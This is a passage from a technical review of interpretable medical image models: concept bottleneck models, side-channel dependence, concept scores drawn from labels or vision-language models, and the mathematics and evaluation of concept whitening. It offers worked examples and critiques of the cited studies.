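3. A language model trained on clinical text turns the name of each concept into another vector. These vectors stay fixed during training.
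4. In the *cross-attention* step, the model compares a concept's query with all the name vectors. It converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the name vectors: softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V. Here Q holds the queries, K and V both hold the name vectors, and d is their length.
5. A separate linear layer for each concept turns its average into a score.
6. The *complement module* adds a few extra concepts with adapters of their own. They have no names, so the model learns a vector to stand in for each name.
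7. A final linear layer computes the diagnosis from the expert and extra scores together.

In the preprint, the extra concepts learn what to detect only from the diagnosis. An additional loss pushes their stand-in vectors away from the expert concepts' name vectors and from each other. But these vectors are the same for every image, so the loss does not prevent an extra score from repeating a known finding or simply encoding the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues label the extra concepts C1 and C2 in their sample explanations and leave describing them in words to future work.

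In the 2026 version, the complement module instead draws the extra concepts from a bank built from medical literature. A clinician can check these concepts, but would still need annotated images to find out whether a score detects the concept it is named after.

The preprint's ablation removes the extra concepts and retrains the model, which gives an idea of what they contribute. The table shows the diagnostic AUROC, averaged over five data splits, with the standard deviation between splits. BrEaST contains breast ultrasound images, and LIDC-IDRI contains CT images of lung nodules.

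| Dataset | Expert concepts only | With two extra concepts (three for SkinCon) | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 0.909 ± 0.018 | 0.940 ± 0.010 | 0.920 ± 0.025 |
| SkinCon | 0.832 ± 0.015 | 0.846 ± 0.019 | 0.799 ± 0.015 |
| BrEaST | 0.878 ± 0.029 | 0.885 ± 0.059 | 0.870 ± 0.061 |
| LIDC-IDRI | 0.902 ± 0.012 | 0.905 ± 0.009 | 0.902 ± 0.012 |

Only the gain on Derm7pt is clearly larger than the variation between splits. On the breast images, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2%. Increasing the number of extra concepts did not help, and the loss that keeps the stand-in vectors apart raised AUROC by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

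Even without extra concepts, the model came close to the black box or beat it in every comparison. The expert lists may have been nearly complete, but the ablation cannot establish this. The model passes on soft scores and trains them jointly with the diagnosis, so the expert concept scores could leak information missing from the lists.

The extra concepts improved some of the expert scores. On the breast images, the average AUROC for detecting concepts rose from 0.73 to 0.78, and the error in the lung nodule concepts fell by about a fifth. This may be because the expert scores no longer had to carry as much additional information about the diagnosis.

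### What the extra accuracy costs

These accuracy figures do not measure how far a diagnosis depends on the side channel, the unnamed part of the model. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring this directly with the *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS). They run the model twice on each image, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at the same value for all images. The SIS is the share of images on which both runs give the same answer. If the answer changes on 400 of 1,000 images, the SIS is 60%. They give a margin of error of 2 percentage points for this example, but the inequality they cite yields about 4.3 at 95% confidence.

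The score counts only changed diagnoses, so it does not detect a side channel that raises a melanoma probability from 0.55 to 0.95. It can also make a model look better than it is when one diagnosis is much more common, since both runs may produce "harmless" nearly every time.

Debot and Marra also count the vectors of a concept embedding model as a side channel, whereas the model's developers hold that all its information flows through the concepts. The example of the two patients supports Debot and Marra, because if the patients have identical concept values but different diagnoses, the difference must come from the unlabelled contents of the vectors.

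They tested five types of model on celebrity photographs, where the concepts are incomplete, and on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and therefore complete. They used only hard concept values to keep information leaked through the scores from confounding the results. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for digit addition with a neural network as the head, which could have solved the task from the concepts alone.

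Adding a penalty for differences between the two runs reduced this reliance, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. In a linear model that classified celebrities in photographs as young or not, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made corrections more effective.

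For digit addition, models with linear heads could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A linear head cannot represent combinations of concepts, so the side channel has to supply them even when the concept list is complete. Choosing a linear head for its readability may therefore move part of the decision into the side channel, which is not readable.

A small side channel offers no protection either, because a single unit can encode a yes-or-no diagnosis. A linear head would then accurately show that the diagnosis depends on that unit. The same applies to the two unnamed concepts in the 2024 preprint. To test whether the diagnosis depends on the concept scores, Wang and colleagues reset high scores to zero, and the AUROC fell to 0.5 at the lowest threshold. But they did not report the effects of named and unnamed scores separately.

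### Auditing a model or trusting its accuracy

The advantage of a strict bottleneck is that a person can check all of its reasoning from findings to diagnosis. Seven yes-or-no concepts have only 128 combinations, so a dermatologist could review the model's answer to every one in an afternoon, even if the head were a neural network. This review becomes impossible once a side channel contributes an arbitrary number.

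But the same model will classify a melanoma as benign if it has none of the seven listed signs, and the explanation that none were found will look reassuring. A model with a side channel might have detected the melanoma, but the listed signs would not account for its prediction.

When the concept list is incomplete, the concept values and a readable head still account for the strict model's prediction, even a wrong one, but they cannot account for the true diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga seems to confuse the two in objecting that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions.

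He would judge a looser model largely by whether its accuracy improves as experts correct more concepts. Debot and Marra had pointed out in 2025 that a model can do well on this kind of test while still basing much of its decision on the side channel. Responding to corrections matters to a clinician who expects to correct the model, but someone who only reads the explanation needs to know how much of the decision it covers.

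Debot and Marra use their method only to score whole models, but it could also help with individual patients. A hospital could display the answer from the named concepts next to the answer from the full model. Where the two differ, the clinician would know that the named concepts do not explain the diagnosis. A collection of such cases would be a sensible place to look for the missing concept.

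## Getting concepts without labels on every image

Adding a concept to a standard CBM requires experts to label it on every training image. For SkinCon, two dermatologists checked 3,205 skin images for 48 concepts, or about 154,000 judgements, and only 22 concepts appeared in at least 50 images. Additional labels may also be unreliable. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) write in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* that medical concepts are often so subtle that even experts disagree about them.

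Several methods avoid most of the work of labeling every image with concepts. They take concept labels from a separate set of example images, a model trained on captions, a small part of the training data, or an estimate of how common each finding is in each disease.

### Fitting a bottleneck to a finished network

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts with a trained network and replaces its last layer. The images with concept labels can come from a different dataset than the one used to train the network.

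1. They fit a concept activation vector, cᵢ, for each concept, using 50 pairs of images with and without it. Eight skin concepts therefore need about 800 labels.
2. They project the activations f(x) of a new image onto each vector: scoreᵢ = f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖².
3. They train a linear head to predict the diagnosis from the scores. A penalty pushes many of its weights to zero, so each diagnosis depends on fewer concepts.

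If the vector for streaks is (1, 2) and an image has activations (3, 1), its streaks score is (3 + 2) / 5 = 1. An image with activations (4, −2) scores 0. As with logits, a dermatologist who wants to mark streaks as present has no obvious number to enter.

The loss in accuracy depends on the concept list. Using 170 concepts to classify everyday photographs into 100 categories reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. The hybrid version, which adds a side channel, reached 68.0%. On skin lesions, a model with eight concepts nearly matched the original network on one dataset but not on a second. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report that a standard CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy on bird images.

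A user can also edit the head. Deleting a misleading concept's weight changes the model's behaviour on every image, whereas an intervention corrects a single prediction.

The new model does not explain how the original network reached its diagnoses, and neither does a black box retrained to accept corrections. The concept scores also depend on what the network learned. Koh and colleagues found that probes recovered knee findings less accurately than a trained bottleneck did. They say accurate concept scores are necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network that has already been trained.

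*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists two other ways to find the concept vectors. One is to subtract the average activations of images without the concept from those of images with it. The other is to split the activations into directions mathematically and name the directions afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts its concepts from the network, then has a multimodal language model summarise and score them. This removes the need for labelled examples, but clinicians can't choose the concepts in advance.

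### Scoring images against phrases

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training brings the vectors of an image and its caption close together, so a developer can turn a phrase into a concept without collecting example images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

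1. A language model lists features that help to identify each class. Experts can also supply the list.
2. The vision-language model scores every phrase against every training image.
3. The developer either uses these scores directly or trains a concept predictor to reproduce them.
4. The developer fits a linear head, usually a sparse one, to predict the label.

The score is normally a cosine similarity. For an image vector v and a text vector t:

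cos(v, t) = v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Suppose a lesion has the image vector (3, 4), "blue-whitish veil" has the text vector (4, 3) and "irregular streaks" has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity with the image is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 for the veil and 15 / 25 = 0.60 for the streaks. Some models, including the one in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), multiply the cosine by the length of the image vector, which does not change the order of the concepts within an image.

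In practice, the scores for present and absent concepts are much closer together. *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification* (Liu, Lin and Tang, 2026) shows two bird photographs in which even clearly present concepts score no more than 0.3, barely above the absent ones. Liu, Lin and Tang attribute this to CLIP's training, which matches whole images with whole captions and so teaches the model little about individual parts.

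A dermatologist cannot tell from a raw score of 0.25 whether a lesion has streaks. A common remedy is to apply a softmax, which converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, but this can hide a finding that is present. Suppose a lesion has both a veil, which scores 0.28, and streaks, which score 0.25. The method Language in a Bottle (LaBo) multiplies the scores by 100 before applying the softmax. The gap of 0.03 becomes 3, so the veil's share is e³, or about 20, times as large as the streaks' share. The veil gets 0.95 and the streaks 0.05, and the dermatologist would conclude that the model had found no streaks.

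LaBo has no concept predictor of its own, so CLIP must run on every new image. Label-free CBMs train a separate network to reproduce the CLIP scores. Vision-language-guided CBMs use Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and draws a box around each. This gives the developer yes-or-no concept labels, and the boxes can be used to discard doubtful detections. Training on cut-outs of the boxed regions discourages the model from inferring a concept from the background.

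The post-hoc CBM's accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 52.0% to 60.0% when phrases replaced labelled examples as the source of concepts, although the list had also grown to 527 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil.

### Spreading a few labels over many images

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperCBM, which still uses expert concept labels but needs them on only some of the training images. Every training image has a diagnosis. For an image without concept labels, HyperCBM finds the most similar labelled images and averages their labels, giving closer images more weight. Suppose the three nearest images lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the first and third are labelled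 as showing a given concept. The weights are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the image's estimated label for that concept is 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71.

HyperCBM represents each concept by a pair of vectors, as concept embedding models do, and links related concepts in a hypergraph. A single link in a hypergraph can join more than two concepts, unlike one in an ordinary graph, so evidence about one finding can adjust the vectors of several others.

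The main test used 671 ultrasound scans for placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply. There are 45 concepts, so labelling 10% of the training scans takes about 2,100 judgements instead of 21,000. With 40% of the labels, HyperCBM graded severity correctly in 78.8% of cases, about the same as a black box (78.2%). The concept scores were much weaker than the diagnoses:

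| Dataset | Concept AUROC, 10% of labels | Concept AUROC, 40% | Concept AUROC, all labels | Diagnosis AUROC, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta ultrasound | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SkinCon | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Using 40% of the concept labels gives most of the benefit of using all of them, but even full labelling produces mediocre concept scores. Concept accuracy is a misleading measure here because a model can score highly by marking nearly every rare finding absent. With 10% of the SkinCon labels, a standard CBM had a concept accuracy of about 88% but an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

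Yang and colleagues also set every concept score above 0.1 to zero, and the AUROC for placenta severity fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on its concepts. But 0.70 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and zeroing a score does not remove the information in the concept's "absent" vector.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues need no concept labels on individual images. Their prior-guided concept predictor starts from a table of how often each finding occurs in each disease, for example an atypical pigment network in 97% of melanomas. An expert can supply these figures in one consultation. During training, the program uses them to draw a random yes or no for each finding in each image, and these values determine which image features the network emphasises. A loss term penalises the network if its average prediction for a disease differs from the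 table. At test time, the network takes only the image as input.

This training does little to make the model learn which melanomas lack a pigment network. The model could recognise melanoma first and then report the usual findings, as the bird models could infer leg colour from the species. It would be useful to compare it with a classifier that predicts the disease and then lists that disease's most common findings, but Nahiduzzaman and colleagues do not include this comparison.

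### Versions designed for medicine

Automatically generated concept lists often include concepts that no image can show. Kim and colleagues proposed a filter for such concepts in medical images in 2023. A simple check of this kind, which needs no labels, is to score each phrase against many images and drop it if its score hardly varies. This check is not sufficient because a score can vary for reasons unrelated to the phrase.

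Explicd, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups its concepts by diagnostic criterion. A language model or experts write several possible descriptions for each criterion, such as "border". Explicd learns which image features to compare with these descriptions, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the matches.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MVP-CBM*, argue that Explicd and similar models are wrong to compare concepts with only the last layer of the image encoder. A pattern of small vessels, for example, produced a stronger response in the seventh layer than in the ninth or eleventh. MVP-CBM therefore scores every concept at every layer. It multiplies each score by a learned measure of how well that layer suits the criterion, drops the weakest contributions and combines the rest.

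On microscope images of nine tissue types, MVP-CBM reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of 97.8%, compared with 94.7% for Explicd and 93.3% for a black-box vision transformer. The transformer did better on retinal photographs (66.6% against 65.5%), so the paper's claim to beat black boxes on all seven datasets is not quite right. More importantly for the explanations, GPT-o1 supplied the diagnostic criteria, and the paper reports no comparison with labels from experts who had examined the individual images.

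ConceptCLIP is designed to improve the scores themselves. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) describes training the model on 23 million images and captions from open-access articles. Terms in the captions were linked to standard entries in a medical dictionary, so "pleural effusion" and its synonyms count as one concept. Training matches each image with its caption, as in CLIP, and also matches each concept with the image region that resembles it most.

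A concept bottleneck model (CBM) built on ConceptCLIP had an AUROC 6.1 percentage points higher than the next best CBM. ConceptCLIP's training images have no region labels, so the model has to infer where a concept in the caption appears. SmartX Lab acknowledges that the best-matching region may be an artefact or noise.

*A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces phrases with measurements. Its toolbox contains 12 image-analysis tools. Some are trained networks, such as one that outlines cell nuclei, and others are hand-written rules, such as one that marks blue-grey or black areas in a lesion. A vision-language model, MedGemma, selects up to three tools for each image. The tools produce maps, and a convolutional network computes the diagnosis from the maps without using the original image.

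A pathologist can check a nucleus outline against the tissue more easily than a similarity score of 0.25. The tools stay fixed while the final network trains, so the diagnosis labels can't change what the tools measure. When Liu and colleagues erased nuclei from the maps, the model classified more lymph node patches as normal, as expected if it associates dense nuclei with cancer.

The model classified 92.3% of these patches correctly, compared with 88.6% for a black box. With only four labelled patches, the figures were about 64% and 57%. Part of this advantage comes from labels that other researchers had already collected to train the tools. MedGemma's choice of tools added little, since picking three at random gave 91.7% and using all the relevant ones gave 92.1%. The final network is also much harder to interpret than a linear head, because a pathologist can see which maps went in but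 not how the network combined them.

### Checking the scores against experts

Debole and colleagues tested LaBo, label-free and vision-language-guided CBMs on three datasets. They gave every model the experts' own list of concepts to rule out badly worded or irrelevant phrases as a cause of poor scores. The concept labels from vision-language models still sometimes differed considerably from the expert annotations, and models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

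They also tested for leakage. They ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, trained one classifier on the true values of the least informative concepts and another on the predicted values, then added concepts one at a time. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values are leaking information about the label. Accurate concepts did not reliably do well on the other measures of quality, including this one, so checking accuracy alone is not enough.

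Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compared concept predictions with expert labels on 10,198 images of white blood cells and on PH2, a set of 200 skin images. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the concept predictions | Blood cells | PH2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| SigLIP, another general model | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million biomedical images with text | 12.2% | 43.8% |
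| ConceptCLIP | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| Table of findings per disease | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Expert labels on the training images | 88.8% | 75.4% |

None of the four vision-language models comes close to a model trained on expert labels, and medical training does not always help. BiomedCLIP does better than CLIP on skin but much worse on blood cells. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vision-language models because F1 depends on the cut-off between "present" and "absent". SigLIP got 58% of the blood cell labels right despite its F1 of 4.6%, so it probably marked almost everything as absent, and a better cut-off might have helped. Using AUROC would have avoided this problem.

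SmartX Lab reports a better result for ConceptCLIP, which improved on BiomedCLIP by an average of 10.4% across 53 concepts in five datasets. However, ConceptCLIP did worse than BiomedCLIP on PH2. A hospital that wants to use text-derived scores would still need some expert labels to check them on its own images and concepts.

The class-level method scores best among those that need no labels on individual images, but its concepts are not always a good basis for diagnosis. When a CBM used these concepts instead of full labels, F1 fell by less than one point on blood cells but from 77% to 45% on PH2. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute the drop on PH2 to the small dataset and poor predictions for two important melanoma signs.

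### Sixty-two concepts for colon polyps

*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a CBM built entirely on text-derived concepts. The model sorts colonoscopy images into conventional polyps, malignant polyps and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale and easy to miss. Its 62 concepts come from three clinical classification systems.

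BiomedCLIP compares patches of each image with each concept's phrase, and the highest patch score becomes the training target for that concept. The CBM then trains jointly on the diagnosis and these targets, with a weight λ on the concept loss. In five-fold cross-validation on 508 images, the CBM reached an F1 of 95.2%, compared with 95.0% for a black-box model.

To find out which concepts mattered, Ji and colleagues took a version of the model with λ = 0.1 and an F1 of 93.79% and set each concept to zero in turn. F1 changed by between −0.80 and +0.40 percentage points, so removing some concepts made the model slightly better. They interpret this as a sign that the model spreads its evidence over many concepts, much as an endoscopist weighs several features at once. The concepts with the largest effects, such as dead tissue, bleeding and a regular vascular network, are ones a specialist would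 recognise as relevant.

The same result would appear if the names explained little, because a network can encode the diagnosis redundantly across 62 units, whatever they are called, so that losing one makes hardly any difference. Several of the study's other results fit this explanation. With λ at 0, the units have no connection to their names, yet F1 was 92.9%, less than a point below the version with λ = 0.1 and well within the roughly two-point variation between folds. Replacing BiomedCLIP with the general CLIP also made almost no difference (93.80% against 93.78%), which would be surprising if the medical content of the scores were important.

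The concept ranking is also weak evidence. The largest drop, 0.80 points, corresponds to about four of the 508 images, and its standard deviation across folds was 0.75. The sixth concept on the list is "friable tissue that bleeds on contact", but a single photograph can hardly show whether contact caused the bleeding.

The concept loss may also have been too weak to make the units represent their intended concepts. If BiomedCLIP's scores are as close together as CLIP's, a unit that always predicts the average might be off by only 0.03. The squared error would be 0.0009, which is negligible next to the loss for a wrong diagnosis. Ji and colleagues find that F1 rises to 94.4% as λ increases to 1, so the targets may help training, but they could do so without measuring the concepts they are named after.

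All the serrated lesions in the dataset were photographed at a lower resolution than the other polyps, so both the CBM and the black box may have learned to recognise the image format. A unit called "pale whitish surface" could encode that format as easily as any other unit.

Ji and colleagues describe the concept values as model-derived signals, not validated clinical labels, and recommend comparing them with labels from gastroenterologists. Zeroing the units of the λ = 0 model would take less work and could be done first. If its F1 changed just as little, the spread of evidence would not be due to the concepts.

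## How concept whitening reshapes a layer

Concept whitening replaces a batch normalisation layer and does not require concept labels for every training image. The new layer first removes the correlation between its channels, then rotates its axes so that a few of them line up with named concepts.

### When different concepts point the same way

Suppose a layer in a skin lesion network has only two channels. Batch normalisation has given each channel a variance of 1, but the two are correlated at 0.8. The covariance matrix Σ, which records how the channels vary together, therefore has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. Plotted as points, the lesions form a long, narrow cloud.

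Suppose also that lesions with irregular streaks average (1, 0.6) in this layer and lesions with a blue-whitish veil average (0.6, 1). The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 = 0.88

which is an angle of 28 degrees. Anyone comparing the directions would conclude that the network hardly distinguishes streaks from a veil. But the cloud is three times as long as it is wide, so a small gap across it can matter more than a large gap along it. In the narrow direction, the two averages lie about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

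### Making the cloud round

Whitening rescales the cloud until it is equally wide in every direction. Let Z be a matrix with one column for each image and one row for each channel, μ the average column, and **1** a column of ones. The whitened activations are

ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ**1**ᵀ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The subtraction moves the centre of the cloud to zero. The condition on W makes the new covariance matrix, WΣWᵀ, the identity matrix I, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

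Many matrices satisfy this condition. Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening, which finds the cloud's main directions, divides by the standard deviation along each, and rotates the result back to its original orientation. The matrix is W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the main directions (the eigenvectors of Σ) and Λ holds the variances along them. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the cloud and 0.2 across it, so W has 1.491 on its diagonal and −0.745 off it.

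The average for streaks moves from (1, 0.6) to (1.04, 0.15), and the average for veil moves from (0.6, 1) to (0.15, 1.04). The angle between the two averages widens from 28 to 74 degrees, and its cosine drops from 0.88 to 0.28.

The two averages are still not at right angles, although the channels are now uncorrelated. Whitening depends on how all the images vary, not on where the concepts lie. It can even move two concepts away from a right angle. If the averages had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), whitening would have changed their cosine from 0 to −0.8.

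The choice of W leaves one freedom, which concept whitening exploits. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its columns have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so that QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by Qᵀ rotates the cloud (or mirrors it) without stretching it, and QᵀW is still a whitening matrix:

(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

A round cloud stays round however it turns, so the developer can choose the rotation that makes the axes meaningful.

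### Turning the axes towards the concepts

A second example shows the rotation alone. Suppose the whitened averages are (0.8, 0.6) for streaks and (−0.6, 0.8) for a veil. These directions are already at right angles, but neither lies on an axis, so both channels respond to streaks. Using the two averages as the columns of Q rotates them onto the axes. Streaks now score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 on the first axis and −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 on the second. The veil scores 0 on the first axis and 1 on the second.

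In general, the layer has d channels and the developer has k concepts, usually far fewer. With qⱼ as column j of Q and nⱼ example images of concept j, the alignment objective is

maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(zᵢ), subject to QᵀQ = I

where j runs over the k concepts, i runs over the examples of concept j, and zᵢ holds the activations of example i. The inner sum, divided by nⱼ, is the average score of the concept's examples on its own axis. In the example, the total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 before the rotation and 2 after it. The constraint prevents the program from raising the total by stretching the axes.

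A rotation cannot change the angle between two concepts. For the averages in the first example, (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), no rotation improves the alignment, so lesions with streaks still score 0.15 on average on the veil axis. The objective also has no term that lowers the scores of images without the concept. It relies on whitening, which gives each axis a mean of zero and a variance of one over the main images.

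### The training loop

Training alternates between the main task and the concepts.

1. The program sends a batch of images from the main task through the network, computes μ and W from that batch, and adjusts the weights before and after the new layer to reduce the classification loss. Q stays fixed.
2. It updates running averages of μ and W, which it will later use on test images.
3. After every 20 batches, it sends a batch of examples of each concept through the network and updates Q to raise the alignment objective. Everything else stays fixed.

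The examples in step 3 need no diagnosis and can come from a different dataset, and the images in step 1 need no concept labels. Step 3 changes only Q, so the concept examples influence the earlier layers only indirectly. If those layers have not learned to detect streaks, the program can only turn an axis towards the most similar feature they have learned.

Computing W exactly for every batch would be slow and can be numerically unstable, so the layer approximates it with Newton iterations. The program divides Σ by the sum of its diagonal entries, starts with P = I, repeatedly replaces P with ½(3P − P³Σ), and then undoes the initial scaling to get W. For a single channel with a scaled variance of 0.25, the correct multiplier is 1/√0.25 = 2, and the iterations give 1.38, 1.74, 1.95 and 2.00. Stopping early leaves some correlation between channels.

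Updating Q needs more care, since an ordinary gradient step would produce axes of unequal length that are no longer at right angles. Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform:

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here η is the step size, and G is the gradient of the negative objective. Column j of G is minus the whitened average of concept j, and the columns for unnamed axes are zero. The new Q is exactly orthogonal for any step size. In the rotation example, the axes have to turn by 36.9 degrees, and one update with η = 0.1 turns them by 6.9 degrees. Chen and colleagues search for a suitable η at every update because a fixed value did not work well.

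With fixed activations and the linear objective above, finding Q is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a textbook solution, although "Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" describes optimisation problems of this type as generally intractable. Updating Q in small steps still makes sense because the activations keep changing while the network trains. Each update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, which did not noticeably slow training.

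### From a feature map to one score

In a convolutional network, each channel is a map with a value for every position in the image. The layer treats every position in every image as a separate sample for whitening. After the rotation, the map on the streaks axis shows where in the image the network responds to streaks.

The alignment step needs one number per map. To get it, Chen and colleagues divide the map into small regions, keep the largest value in each (max pooling) and average the results. For example, a four-by-four map with a single 8 and fifteen zeros has a plain average of 0.5 and a maximum of 8. Max pooling over two-by-two regions gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. This pooled average is a compromise between the plain average, which suits colours and textures that fill an image, and the maximum, which suits an object in one place.

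The pooled average, a compromise between the maximum and the plain average, performed well in both early and late layers. Chen and colleagues measured *concept purity*, the AUROC for separating images of a concept from images of other concepts along that concept's axis. For "bed", the pooled average reached 0.69 in the second layer and 0.91 in the sixteenth. The maximum reached 0.59 and 0.90, and the plain average 0.69 and 0.85.

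### Accuracy on photographs of places

The main tests in 2020 used Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene, such as bedrooms and airfields. For concept examples, Chen and colleagues cut out objects from another dataset, MS COCO, in which people have drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object. They started from trained networks, replaced one batch normalisation layer with a concept whitening layer, and trained for one more epoch, or pass over the data.

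| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The figures are averages over five runs with three randomly chosen concepts each, and over different positions for the new layer. Every difference is below one percentage point. Aligning nine concepts instead of three reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues do not report training the original networks for an extra epoch too, so the slight gains in the last two rows may not be due to whitening.

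Good accuracy is less surprising with concept whitening than with a bottleneck, because whitening and rotation are both reversible and so discard no information about the image. A CBM loses information when it reduces a knee x-ray to ten numbers.

### Do the concepts separate?

To test whether concepts point in different directions, Chen and colleagues aligned seven concepts in the sixteenth layer of a ResNet-18. They computed the cosine between the activations of every pair of example images. For each pair of concepts, they then divided the average cosine between images of different concepts by the geometric mean of the two concepts' own averages. A ratio near 1 for aeroplanes and beds means that the activations for an aeroplane and a bed are about as similar as those for two images of the same concept.

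| Layer | Ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity | Average cosine between different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Batch normalisation, with an extra loss for classifying concepts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The network in the middle row had learned to classify the concepts from its first few channels, yet the concepts' directions remained almost as close as before. A layer can therefore contain enough information to tell concepts apart without wide angles between their directions.

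Whitening also spread out images of the same concept. A ratio of 0.35 and a between-concept cosine of 0.05 imply a within-concept cosine of about 0.14, compared with roughly 0.8 in the standard network. Two images of beds are therefore only slightly more similar to each other than to an image of an aeroplane. The test also doesn't separate the two effects of whitening. Centring alone might account for part of the improvement, because batch normalisation's learned shift can move all the points away from zero and raise every cosine.

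### Purity, and what the axes respond to

Chen and colleagues compared the purity of concepts learned by concept whitening with that of concepts found by three methods in an unmodified network. Two methods, TCAV and interpretable basis decomposition, fit a direction for each concept. The third picks the single channel that ranks the concept best. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, concept whitening generally, though not always, gave higher purity. In the whitened network, purity rose between the second and sixteenth layers, from 0.82 to 0.99 for "airplane" and from 0.76 to 0.97 for "person".

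The comparison put the fitted directions at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues trained them to separate cropped objects from whole scenes, then tested them on separating one kind of cropped object from 79 others. A direction that mainly detects cropping would do well in training but badly in the test. The error bars come from splitting the test images into five parts, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the network were retrained.

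The images that score highest on an axis indicate what it detects. In the sixteenth layer, the top-scoring images on the "airplane" axis were aeroplanes. In the second layer, they mostly showed a white or grey object against blue, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. One photograph of a blue bed therefore ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but the order reversed deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that such simple patterns could help people define new concepts.

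These early patterns depend partly on how the program reduces a map to one score. With the pooled average, the second layer's "person" axis picked out dark backgrounds with vertical lights, but with the plain average it picked out dense texture. An axis can also be named after a concept that has no examples in the main dataset. The "umbrella" axis responded to tents, and the "bench" axis to slats and wood grain. A clinical team would need to look at the highest-scoring images for an axis called "streaks" before trusting it.

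### How much an axis matters

A pure axis may still have no effect on the label. To measure its effect, Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on one axis among the test images, leave all the others in place and see how much worse the predictions become:

concept importance of axis j = loss after shuffling axis j / original loss

If shuffling the streaks axis raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.50, the concept importance is 1.25. A value of 1 means shuffling made no difference. The loss can cover the whole task or only one class.

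On Places365, the importance scores made sense. "Airplane" was important for recognising airfields but not bedrooms, where its score was near 1, and "book" was important for libraries. But each score measures the importance of a whole axis, so any other information on the "book" axis counts towards the importance of books. The measure can also miss a concept that the network uses if other axes carry the same evidence. Because the score is an average over many images, it does not explain why one patient received a diagnosis.

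### A test of what else an axis contains

Mahinpei and colleagues included concept whitening in their experiments on leakage. They trained a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two of its eight axes with the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two axes reached an AUROC above 0.8. They examined a run in which both exceeded 0.9 and the correlations and cosines had also fallen as intended.

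They then trained a second network to recognise each of the three concepts using only the full map from one axis. It was more than 95% accurate for every concept on every axis, including the unnamed ones. Always answering "no" would have been about 83% accurate, assuming equal numbers of each digit. The axis for "is a 1" therefore contained enough information to recognise a 2 or a 3.

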